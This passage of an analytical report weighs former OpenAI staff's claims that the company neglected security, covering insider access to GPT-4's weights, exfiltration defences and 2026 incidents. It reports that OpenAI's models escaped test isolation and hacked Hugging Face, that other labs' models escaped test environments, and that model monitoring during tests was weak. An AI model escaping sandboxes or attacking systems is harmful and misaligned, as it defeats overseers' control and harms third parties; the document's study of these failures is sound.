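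The researchers and Greenblatt deny leaking anything confidential. Korbak's job included talking to outsiders, since he was OpenAI's technical contact for an outside investigation of how its agents had hacked Hugging Face. He said the company gave him its reason only verbally and without details. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" in a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang said OpenAI's only stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email, through a permission she had asked the company to remove. OpenAI told the Journal it had no problem with the access itself.

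OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once. Its statement of 9 October, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also said, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." Taken literally, that covers Aschenbrenner too. But it leaves the same ambiguity as the 2024 denial, because a company can say this sincerely and still punish a leak more harshly when the leaker has already annoyed it.

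These dismissals are only weak evidence about what happened in 2024, because one disputed case can't prove another and OpenAI's managers and policies had changed in the meantime. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong incentives not to admit it, which applies to both cases. The three researchers gave Aschenbrenner's defence a little support when they wrote, in the open letter described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, that OpenAI had encouraged staff to draw on independent safety organisations. But they had the same interest as Aschenbrenner in saying so, and they were describing a later period.

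Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how employees may deal with outside auditors. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. When it gave the evaluation group METR access to its systems that autumn, it told employees to share information freely except in certain categories, such as the designs of its models. If OpenAI had given its staff a list like that in 2023, Aschenbrenner could have checked whether it covered planning dates before he sent the document, and his colleagues could have judged for themselves whether he had leaked anything.

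## Saunders' testimony: who could have stolen GPT-4

In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024, William Saunders said that OpenAI's security had flaws for "long periods of time" while he worked there. He wrote that these flaws "would have allowed me or hundreds of other engineers" to "bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced AI systems including GPT-4". His claim was about OpenAI's own engineers, whereas Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo was about foreign spies.

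He gave no further detail, so a lot depends on how one reads those few words.

### What he claimed

The word "bypass" implies that the company had decided most engineers should not be able to take the model, but failed to enforce that decision. A manager who checked the list of authorised people might have found it short and sensible, and believed the model was safe.

Saunders said that he too would have had to bypass the controls, although his research gave him more reason than most to handle the weights. If even he wasn't allowed to copy GPT-4, OpenAI's formal rules were probably fairly strict.

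To steal a model, a thief has to open the file and then get it out of the company's computers. Saunders claimed that engineers could have done both, though he was probably better placed to know about opening the file than about getting it out.

Saunders said the flaws "would have allowed" theft, but he didn't accuse anyone of stealing a model or say that hundreds of engineers knew about them. Perhaps only a few had noticed the flaws. The danger to OpenAI depended heavily on how many had, and he gave no number.

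Saunders wrote of "periods", which suggests that the flaws came and went. If so, somebody probably fixed at least some of them, though the plural is weak evidence for that.

In the transcript of the spoken testimony published by Hendrix, Saunders says "employees" where he had written "engineers". "Employees" would include recruiters and accountants, who generally can't log in to the machines that hold the models. The written text is probably more reliable, because he had time to choose his words and the transcript garbles another phrase in the same passage.

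### Eighteen months and hundreds of engineers

Saunders worked at OpenAI from 2021, according to Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* (2024), the notes to a podcast interview with him. He resigned on 15 February 2024. Aschenbrenner gave only a year for the end of GPT-4's training, but OpenAI's system card, the safety document released with the model, dates it to August 2022. Saunders therefore worked at the company for about eighteen months after the model was finished. Training software usually saves unfinished versions of a model during training, so a thief might have found something worth taking a little earlier.

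The phrase "long periods" leaves unclear how much of those eighteen months Saunders meant. It could describe two gaps of six weeks or a flaw that stayed open for a year. A security engineer might consider even a week a long time to leave open a flaw that exposed the company's most valuable file.

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a thief could have given a competitor a model the public had never seen. After the release, anyone could pay to use GPT-4 through OpenAI's service, but only someone with the weights could run it without OpenAI's knowledge or remove its safeguards.

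Press reports at the time put OpenAI's staff at fewer than 400 in early 2023 and about 770 that November. "Hundreds" means at least 200 people, about a quarter of the company in November and more than half of it at the start of the year. So Saunders must have meant flaws that an ordinary engineer could have used, not just a small group of administrators with special powers. Perhaps "hundreds" was his rough way of saying "most of the engineers". He did not explain how he arrived at the figure.

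### What the senators did not ask

No senator asked Saunders about the vulnerabilities. He came back to security three times in his answers, but always in general terms. He said companies would have to "nail security" before building systems that could help make biological weapons, and that OpenAI was reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow its researchers. He also warned that a foreign government might steal an advanced system before its makers understood how dangerous it was.

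The Senate Judiciary Committee's page for the hearing lists the four witnesses' testimonies but no written answers to the follow-up questions senators often send. Saunders gave the podcast interview three months before he testified. Its introduction describes him as a signatory of the "Right to Warn" letter and doesn't mention security flaws.

In the testimony and at the hearing, Saunders did not specify:

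- what the flaws were, or which systems they affected
- when each one began and ended
- how he learned of them
- whether he or anyone else reported them
- whether OpenAI fixed them, and how quickly
- whether anyone ever used them

Saunders did not work in security, so how he learned of the flaws is especially important. *Principles for the AGI Race*, his essay about his time at OpenAI, describes his teams' goal as preparing for AGI and what might follow it. His sentence about the flaws does not show how he learned of them. He might have come across one while doing his own work, which would make him a first-hand witness, read an internal notice about one that the security staff had just closed, or heard colleagues complain about one.

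The testimony is also consistent with very different degrees of blame. Suppose a flaw went unnoticed for eight months and OpenAI fixed it the day an engineer found it. Hundreds of people could have stolen GPT-4 during those months, but the company would have responded well. If engineers had instead reported the flaw in the first week and managers had left it open for the rest of the eight months, the managers would have been negligent, though the opportunity for theft would have been the same.

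Saunders had decent reasons to be brief. Publicly describing an unfixed flaw would help thieves, and former employees generally have to keep a company's secrets even when they are free to criticise it. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director who sat beside him, told the senators that she could elaborate only as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed. But saying whether he had reported the flaws probably would not have helped a thief or revealed much about OpenAI's systems. The senators could also have asked him for the details in private, and it is not publicly known whether they did.

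### How a company protects weights from its own staff

An AI company's researchers need to run its models and its customers pay to use them, so the company has to let people use the weights without letting them take a copy.

The most obvious protection is to give very few people access to the file itself. Most researchers only need to send a model questions and read its answers, which they can do through software without access to the file. Researchers who study the model's internal workings need more than that, but they can often run their experiments on the company's computers and take away only the results.

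A company can require a second person to approve each request from the people who do need the file. A thief then needs an accomplice, or a colleague who approves requests without reading them. Approval works best when requests are rare and specific. An engineer who has to approve forty a day will soon stop reading them.

Logging means keeping a record of who opened which file, when, and from which machine. It makes theft riskier because the company can find out afterwards who did it, but it doesn't stop a theft by itself. Somebody has to read the logs or write software that raises an alarm, and the people whose actions the logs record must not be able to edit them.

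A company can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. This works because weights are enormous and most of what researchers legitimately take out is small. Take a hypothetical model whose weights fill one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits. (OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.) The time a copy takes is the size divided by the speed:

- At 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary office connection, the copy takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes.
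- At a limit of 10 megabits per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days.

A thief could finish the faster copy in a couple of hours. The slower one would take about nine days, so security staff who checked outgoing traffic once a day would have about nine chances to notice it. The limit would barely affect an honest researcher, since 100 megabytes of results would take 80 seconds to send.

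Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind to protect its model weights. That suggests such limits were not yet standard at AI companies in 2023, so OpenAI would probably not have been unusual if it had none.

These protections overlap, so a flaw in one may not be enough to allow a theft. An engineer who opens a file without permission may still trip an alarm or be stopped by the limit on outgoing data. If Saunders was right that hundreds of engineers could have completed a theft, either several protections failed at once or OpenAI lacked some of them. If he knew only that they could have opened the file, he described a serious flaw but overstated what an engineer could have done with it.

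*Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with a RAND researcher, discusses how thieves can also reach weights through a company's suppliers. An outsider could also use a flaw open to any engineer by taking over one engineer's account. The "hundreds of other engineers" Saunders mentioned therefore had hundreds of accounts that an intruder might have tried to take over.

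### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI published a post on securing AI infrastructure in May 2024, about three months after Saunders resigned. It proposed six measures to protect advanced AI, including chips that keep weights encrypted until use, stronger isolation of the networks that hold those weights, and audits designed for AI systems. The post was mostly a proposal for what the industry should build, and some of the technology still needed research. It is evidence that OpenAI's security staff understood the problem in 2024, but it has very little information about what protected GPT-4 in 2023.

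In June 2024 the company followed it with a more concrete description of its research systems. OpenAI said that more than one person had to approve access to the storage that held research models' weights, and that its network blocked outgoing traffic except to approved destinations. If that was accurate, the company nominally had several of the right protections by then. The description doesn't contradict Saunders, though. He had left four months earlier, he never denied that the company had controls, and a list of controls can't show whether each one worked.

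The company also made more general assurances that summer. In the *Letter to OpenAI* that Senator Schatz's office published, senators asked Sam Altman how OpenAI identified and dealt with cybersecurity threats. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois replied that the company took its role in developing safe and secure AI "very seriously", according to ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe*. Saunders may have had statements like this in mind when he told the subcommittee that OpenAI "publicly claims to take security seriously".

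OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied directly to Saunders' statement about GPT-4. Bourgeois disputed Aschenbrenner's account of the company's security in the July 2024 story carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, but that was two months before Saunders testified. The lack of a reply is weak evidence that Saunders was right, because a company has little to gain from arguing in public about how easily its staff could have stolen from it, and a detailed denial might reveal how its defences work.

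In August 2026, OpenAI said that it was "further controlling access to model weights" because its agents had hacked Hugging Face during testing and because of the abilities of its coming model, Astra. So OpenAI thought it could still tighten access, but any company with a more dangerous model to protect might say the same, and the statement doesn't show what controls there were on GPT-4.

The other statement came in November, when OpenAI answered Reuters' questions about its shared code repository.

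### The shared code repository

Programmers call a single repository like OpenAI's a monorepo. Companies often use one because it makes code easier to reuse and lets an engineer fix a problem everywhere at once. The drawback is wide access to code, which five people complained about to Reuters in the report that NDTV carried.

The same people said, in the company's favour, that the monorepo was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some attackers. The complexity was never much of a defence against OpenAI's own engineers, who worked in the monorepo every day, and it has become a weaker one against outsiders now that AI agents can search through so much material.

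Saunders said that OpenAI's controls had flaws, and he never mentioned the monorepo. OpenAI replied that the monorepo does not hold the weights and that much of its most sensitive work sits in restricted repositories. This does not answer Saunders, because strict controls can also have flaws.

The open repository doesn't prove his claim either. Engineers have to read code to do their jobs, but a company normally stores its model weights separately, with their own permissions. An engineer who could read all of GPT-4's training code might still have had no access to the model itself. OpenAI could have protected its weights well even if it was careless with its code, and it would have had good reason to, since only the weights would give a thief a working model.

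The repository makes Saunders' account a little more plausible. Code can show how a company's internal systems work, so when more people can read it, more people might notice a mistake in those systems. Broad access also suggests that OpenAI generally preferred convenience to secrecy, though it might still have made an exception for its most valuable files.

Another part of the Reuters report supports him better. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, or closed-off environments, where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the changes did not always get a security check. A tool that runs a model needs access to it, so an unreviewed change to such a tool is a likely source of the kind of flaw Saunders described.

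OpenAI said that it "now conducts" regular reviews, and pointed to its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, who joined in October 2024. Reuters didn't report the company saying that it had conducted such reviews while Saunders worked there. However, the three sources were worried about attacks from outsiders, and Reuters didn't report that any of them had seen a flaw that exposed weights. Their accounts are evidence of conditions in which Saunders' claim could be true, but they don't confirm it.

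Saunders was probably right that OpenAI's controls had serious flaws at some point in those eighteen months. He said so under oath, he worked with the company's models, and software that changes as fast as OpenAI's usually has flaws. It is much less certain that hundreds of engineers could have taken a copy of GPT-4 out of the company without anyone stopping them.

### What would confirm or refute him

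OpenAI almost certainly has relevant records, because engineers who find a flaw normally open a ticket in a tracking system, recording what the problem is, how serious it is, and later when somebody fixed it. Tickets from August 2022 to February 2024 could put dates on the "long periods" and show whether managers knew about a flaw and left it open.

| Record | What would support Saunders | What would count against him |
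|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability tickets | A serious flaw in the protection of the weights that stayed open for months | Only flaws that OpenAI fixed within days of their appearance |
| Permission records | Hundreds of ordinary accounts could reach the flawed system | Only a handful of administrators could reach it |
| Network settings | No effective limit on large transfers out of the company | Limits or blocks that would have stopped a copy of GPT-4 |
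| Outside tests from the period | Testers who started with an ordinary engineer's account reached the weights | Testers tried this several times and failed |

A lack of tickets would not show that OpenAI's systems were secure, because people only open tickets for flaws they have noticed. Old permission records, if OpenAI kept them, would be a good way to check Saunders' claim that "hundreds" of engineers could have stolen GPT-4.

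Saunders claimed only that people could have stolen GPT-4. Access logs could reveal that somebody did copy it, which would be far worse than anything he alleged. Logs showing no theft would be reassuring but would not refute his claim.

Many outside security audits check that a company has certain controls and follows its own procedures. OpenAI could have passed such an audit while someone with an engineer's account could still reach the weights. A better test is to give skilled outsiders an ordinary engineer's account and ask them to try to steal a model. If OpenAI commissioned such a test in 2023, it doesn't seem to have published the result.

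OpenAI has since arranged something similar. On 3 November 2026, it announced that researchers from Cathedral Systems, the startup that had just broken into Anthropic, would use its models to test its defences. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reproduces the post. OpenAI also raised its rewards for reporting flaws to as much as $172,000 for an exceptional finding, after paying the Hacktron AI researchers $6,500. These tests may find flaws that exist now, but they can't show what an engineer could have reached in 2023.

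Saunders could clear up part of this by saying whether he saw the flaws first-hand, roughly how long they lasted and whether anyone reported them. He would not need to explain how any of them worked.

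## Whether OpenAI gave security a low priority

William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner both claimed that OpenAI chose speed over security when the two conflicted. This claim goes further than Saunders's account of security flaws, since a company can work hard on security and still have flaws that bad. Aschenbrenner told Patel that managers called security their number one priority but didn't treat it as one when basic measures required serious money or sacrifices. Saunders told the Senate that OpenAI was reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow its researchers. He expected the company to reply that it was improving, but said that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time.

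### How to test the claim

Security flaws alone are weak evidence of a company's priorities, because every large company has some. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI had a security incident that could have happened to a very careful company. Attackers compromised TanStack, an open-source library that many companies use, and through it reached two OpenAI employees' devices. According to Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026), the attackers took a limited number of login credentials, and OpenAI isolated the affected systems and announced what had happened within days.

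If OpenAI gave security a low priority, its choices should show it in four areas:

- Budget: it spent less on security than its secrets were worth protecting.
- Staff: it employed too few security people for its size, or gave them too little power over researchers.
- Delays: it rarely held back a release or slowed research to make its systems safer from theft.
- Warnings: its managers ignored reports of problems or acted on them slowly.

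Almost all the public evidence is about warnings. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published its security budget for 2023 or the size of its security team.

Even the number of security staff could be a misleading measure of OpenAI's priorities, because the whole company was growing quickly. It went from 1,000 employees to more than 3,000 during the year that the engineer Calvin French-Owen worked there, according to NDTV's *Pretty Workable*. Suppose it had 30 security staff at the start of that year and 60 at the end. The team would have doubled, but its share of the workforce would have fallen from 3 percent to 2 percent.

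Other AI companies had small security teams too. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey (2024) recalls that in 2022 he and one colleague were Anthropic's entire security team, both part-time. Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI then, but its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. If even Anthropic had nobody working full-time on security, OpenAI's priorities may have been normal for the industry.

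The best evidence that OpenAI accepted delays in this period is the release of GPT-4. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company waited six months to release the model after finishing it. So OpenAI was willing to wait, at least when it had a lead. But it spent much of that time testing the model's behavior and making it safer to use, which did not protect the model from theft.

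### The warnings before 2026

As co-head of the Superalignment team, Jan Leike knew OpenAI's leaders much better than Aschenbrenner or Saunders did. When he resigned in May 2024, he complained in a thread on X, which Goldman and Kahn reported, that safety had lost out to "shiny products". He mentioned security once, first in a list of subjects, including monitoring and confidentiality, that he thought deserved much more of OpenAI's effort.

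Leike gave no example of a security lapse or of a security measure that managers had refused. His most specific complaint was that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. The thread is good evidence that a senior manager thought OpenAI neglected safety in general, but weaker evidence about security. Sam Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had "a lot more to do", but didn't say whether that included security.

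The Reuters report carried by NDTV describes the earliest warnings. Its five sources said staff had raised concerns with top leaders and the board before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. These employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. Some concluded from the response that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security.

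If this is right, Aschenbrenner was not the first to complain, and the problem was not new to managers in 2023. But the report gives the employees' impression of the managers' motives, not what the managers told them. It also doesn't describe what the employees wanted OpenAI to do. A manager who turns down an expensive proposal may still care about security but think the money would do more good elsewhere.

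According to Reuters, three people complained that OpenAI didn't regularly review the security of its internal tools, a claim that depends less on impressions. Reuters did not say which years the complaint covered. Reviews take engineers' time, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to skip them.

### The emails of 2026

In September 2026, Frenkel and colleagues reported in the New York Times the clearest case of OpenAI putting a deadline ahead of a warning. Two employees had emailed top executives, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the full story, which DT Next also printed, the executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said that OpenAI added no security protocols.

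Some months later, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems, as the company acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The break-in brought new scrutiny of OpenAI's security.

Reporters at the Times had seen the messages, so this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Unlike the earlier accounts, it also includes the managers' reason, which was speed. Readers still can't tell from the story what the employees proposed, how long it would have taken or whether it would have prevented the attack.

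The emails were also about a different danger, because the two employees worried about what AI models might do during testing, while Aschenbrenner worried about spies and Saunders about engineers. These problems overlap, since a model, a spy or an engineer could exploit a badly isolated test system. But a company could monitor its models carelessly and still protect their weights well.

Employees told the Times that this was part of a pattern. Over several months, they said, workers had raised concerns about testing and asked about vulnerabilities in software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said managers had brushed the questions aside or acted too slowly. OpenAI seems to have responded little better to its automatic alarms. Its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, according to a letter to the company published by Rep. Casar's office,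 but the evaluations continued.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company took all reports of security problems seriously and had internal channels for them. The story quotes no denial of the emails. Pusateri conceded that OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" in improving its security.

### Hacktron and other outsiders

Hacktron AI researchers reached OpenAI's main code repository on 25 July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*. They were working under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. They said they stopped once they had proved they could get in, and that they didn't study or download the source code.

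Their route began at OpenAI's public discussion forum, which runs on another company's software. Part of that software was out of date. Keeping software up to date is routine work, so this is slightly stronger evidence that OpenAI gave security a low priority than a flaw nobody knew about would be. However, OpenAI reportedly fixed the problem within 14 hours of being told about it, which is evidence against the claim.

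In Slack messages that the Times saw, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, told the researchers it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised. Mohan Pedhapati of Hacktron told the Times that OpenAI still seemed to have the security practices of a startup, relying on other companies' services for critical work instead of building its own. "Why are you using Slack to build your nuclear Manhattan projects?" he asked.

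His point about bought software applies to other AI companies too. Cathedral Systems got into Anthropic that autumn through software Anthropic had bought from suppliers. But software a company writes itself isn't automatically safer, since fewer outsiders will have looked for its flaws.

In September 2026 the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, one of its analysts, said the report stalled in the bounty programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They were all responsive, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. It paid the foundation $500, which Wardle thought low for such a serious flaw. This is better evidence of a poor system for handling reports than of managers who didn't care. But a researcher without friends at OpenAI might have waited much longer.

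Joshua Saxe of the security firm Abundant Security told the Times that OpenAI had "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". Saxe and Hacktron both sell security, so they have some interest in making AI companies look badly defended, though Hacktron did demonstrate its point by getting in.

### OpenAI's promises and actions

Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, told the Times in 2024 that the company "started investing in security years before ChatGPT", a remark carried by The Star. He was well placed to know, and nobody has contradicted him. If he was right, OpenAI was investing in security before its critics went public. But he gave no figures, and a company can invest in security for years and still spend far too little. OpenAI's spokesperson gave no figures either when she disputed Aschenbrenner's "characterisations of our security" in the statement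 that Hollingworth reprinted.

In July 2023 OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and trust, including to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insider threats to protect unreleased model weights. AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023) summarises the progress report that OpenAI published that October. So the company had publicly committed to protecting weights from its own staff while Saunders still worked there, months before any of the three accounts became public.

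OpenAI made more detailed promises in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. It would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. If a model's risk before safeguards reached "high" in any area, or seemed likely to, OpenAI would harden its security by the time the model reached that level. This "might require" allowing access only to a list of named people and restricting who could see "algorithmic secrets or model weights".

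These are much the same measures that would have addressed Aschenbrenner's and Saunders's concerns, but the promise did not apply to GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't rate it as high-risk. The company first treated a product as high-risk in July 2025, nineteen months after it published the framework.

There is a good argument for that design, since security is expensive and it makes sense to spend the most on the models that could do the most harm. Aschenbrenner himself wasn't very worried about the theft of GPT-4's weights. But OpenAI acknowledged in the framework that hardening security needs "adequate lead time", which is why he wanted companies to start early.

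Tying security to how dangerous a model is also leaves out secrets that are valuable for other reasons. A training method that OpenAI first used in a medium-risk model could help a rival build a high-risk one, but the medium rating would not have triggered extra protection for the method.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the first version in April of that year, is firmer, changing "might require" to "will require" and listing more security measures. For high-capability models, OpenAI promised to limit access to what people need for their jobs, regularly audit that access, have more than one person approve changes to critical infrastructure, keep security staff on call around the clock, and have outsiders audit its controls. It also promised formal security reviews during engineering work. If the unreviewed changes to internal tools that Reuters' sources described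 continued after July 2025, OpenAI may have broken its own rules, but Reuters' report doesn't settle whether it did.

Some of these promises now also serve a legal purpose. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is intended to meet California's requirements for large AI developers and the cybersecurity provisions of the European code of practice. Breaking such promises would therefore be riskier than it was in 2023.

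OpenAI launched its bug bounty programme in April 2023, but paying outsiders to find flaws does little to limit what employees can access. Most of its other publicly known security measures date from spring 2024 or later. OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee eleven days after Leike's thread. In June it added Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, to the committee and the board. Nakasone was well qualified to advise on foreign espionage. Altman also sat on the committee at first, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions.

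OpenAI published its response to the committee's recommendations on 16 September, a day before Saunders testified. It said it was dividing up internal information more strictly and adding staff to its round-the-clock security teams. Stuckey, previously security chief at the data company Palantir, arrived the next month. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had limited which employees could know about sensitive projects, moved some of its technology onto computers with no outside connection and installed fingerprint scanners at some doors. The newspaper said the company had started tightening security in the summer of 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025.

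One staffing decision, however, seems to suggest that OpenAI gave security a low priority. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* relayed a 2025 report by The Information that OpenAI had dismissed some members of its insider risk team, which guards against leaks of secrets such as model weights. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals and said that it needed to adapt the team to a wider range of threats as the company grew. That could be true, since companies do replace staff whose skills no longer fit, but it is unclear from the coverage whether OpenAI hired replacements.

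OpenAI made its largest known commitment of staff to security in August 2026. A source told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to that work. Brockman confirmed the proportion to Stratechery and added that OpenAI had used Astra, its newest model, to find and fix flaws in its own systems. At the end of September the company paused training of its most advanced models and said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns.

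| Date | Step | Promise or action | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | OpenAI starts investing in security, according to Knight | Action, size unknown | Before the public criticism |
| April 2023 | Bug bounty programme | Action | Before the public criticism |
| July 2023 | Voluntary commitments to the White House | Promise | Before the public criticism |
| December 2023 | First Preparedness Framework | Promise | Before the public criticism |
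| May and June 2024 | Safety and Security Committee; Nakasone's appointment | Action | Within weeks of Leike's thread |
| October 2024 | Stuckey arrives as security chief | Action | A month after Saunders' testimony |
| April 2025 | Revised Preparedness Framework | Promise | After |
| By July 2025 | Tighter internal access | Action, according to the press | After |
| August 2026 | A quarter of production engineers move to security | Action | After the Hugging Face attack and Hacktron's entry |
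| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Action | After further incidents |

The public evidence from before the spring of 2024 that OpenAI was working on security consists mainly of the bug bounty programme, two sets of promises and Knight's remark. OpenAI surely did more, because companies rarely publicise their defences. Its June 2024 description of how it protected research models also suggests that some controls already existed.

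The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that OpenAI doesn't always give security a low priority. The company gave up a planned release during intense competition, partly because its own researchers had objected. But the decision came after a series of public embarrassments, so it is weak evidence of what managers would have done in 2023, when nobody outside the company was watching.

### Reading the evidence of 2026 back into 2023

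The 2026 emails may not show how OpenAI treated security in 2023, because the company had changed so much. By 2026 it had several times as many employees, a different security chief and models that could hack by themselves. It was also under more pressure to release its models. It had the best model in the world in 2023, but by 2026 its competitors were close behind or ahead. OpenAI's managers may have become less careful as its lead shrank.

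A better argument is that OpenAI had far more reason to take security seriously in 2026, after it had made detailed promises, hired experienced people and suffered a well-publicised break-in. If its executives still put a release date ahead of better monitoring, they were probably no stricter in 2023, when they had less to lose. Some of the same people were also in charge in both years. OpenAI employees told the Times that Brockman and Stuckey made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and Brockman has been at the company since it began.

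The people who told Reuters about warnings in 2022 were describing the relevant period, but they spoke in late 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and an engineer's arrest over a hidden recorder. People who have just seen something go wrong tend to remember their earlier doubts as clearer than they were. Emails or meeting notes from 2022 would be much better evidence.

There are also fewer independent sources than there seem to be. Aschenbrenner, Saunders and Leike all worked on the same team and presumably discussed these worries. Outsiders can't tell whether any of Reuters' five sources also spoke to the Times. (The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as its stories disclose, but that has no bearing on whether the emails are real.) Hacktron and Objective-See are clearly independent of the employees, because they found the flaws themselves, but they know little about how OpenAI's managers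 make decisions.

The critics may not have been typical, either. In June 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that most OpenAI employees seemed content under Altman. Their contentment is some evidence about whether he was a good chief executive, but much weaker evidence about security, since a recruiter or product designer would have had no particular reason to know how OpenAI protected its weights.

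OpenAI's security improvements aren't necessarily admissions that its earlier security was inadequate. American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, partly because doing so would discourage repairs. A company that triples in size in a year also needs more security than before, even if its old arrangements were adequate when it was small. Growth is a good explanation for Stuckey's appointment and the revised framework.

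Normal growth explains the events of August 2026 less well, because companies don't usually move a quarter of their production engineers at once. Brockman called the shift "a cultural change in a lot of ways". When the interviewer asked why OpenAI hadn't done it sooner, Brockman said its best engineers had built a more secure sandbox early in the year, and searching for flaws a couple of months earlier would have achieved much less because the models were less capable.

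That is a fair reason for not using AI to look for flaws before 2026, but it doesn't explain the older complaints, because a company can restrict who reads its research notes and review changes to its internal tools without an AI model.

The evidence that OpenAI gave security a low priority is therefore strong for the first half of 2026 and only moderate for 2023. OpenAI probably favoured speed over security in both periods. Aschenbrenner makes the stronger claim that OpenAI chose speed every time the two conflicted. Confirming this would require a list of those decisions, and nobody has published one.

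### The value of speed and openness

Favouring speed isn't necessarily a mistake. Reuters noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to keep a fairly open research culture because it attracts staff and helps lead to breakthroughs. Many AI researchers came from universities, where people discuss unfinished work freely. If OpenAI had barred its teams from sharing their work with each other in 2022, some researchers might have left for a more open competitor and taken what they knew with them.

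Openness can also make a company safer. Engineers who can read other teams' code can notice mistakes in it. Safety researchers need to know what their colleagues are building to object to it, and strict secrecy would have made that harder for Saunders and Aschenbrenner. The shared code repository had these advantages, but leaving research notes where the entire company could read them is much harder to defend.

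Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, thinks AI companies have little choice but to put speed ahead of security, even security against America's greatest adversaries. He wrote on X that with competition so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

DePue agrees with Aschenbrenner and Saunders about what the companies do, but he puts the blame on competition more than on any one company's managers. If he is right, OpenAI's rivals should make similar choices. Some evidence supports this, as Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped from test environments and attacked other systems. Daniel Kokotajlo told the Times that very bad security and sloppy training made this "in some sense" a problem specific to OpenAI, but that the other companies weren't much better.

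Competition should also give a company a reason to protect its secrets, because a rival who steals them catches up. But a theft may never happen, or may go unnoticed for years, while everyone notices a late release within weeks. Much of the harm from a theft by a foreign state would also fall on the rest of the country instead of the company. A company that looked only after its own interests would therefore spend too little on security, even if its managers were sensible.

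DePue's argument works best for measures that slow research down a lot, such as keeping each team's work secret from the others. It is a poor excuse for leaving forum software out of date or neglecting a bug report, because fixing those things would hardly have affected the race. Competition also didn't stop OpenAI from moving a quarter of its production engineers to security in August 2026, although by then it had just seen how damaging a failure could be.
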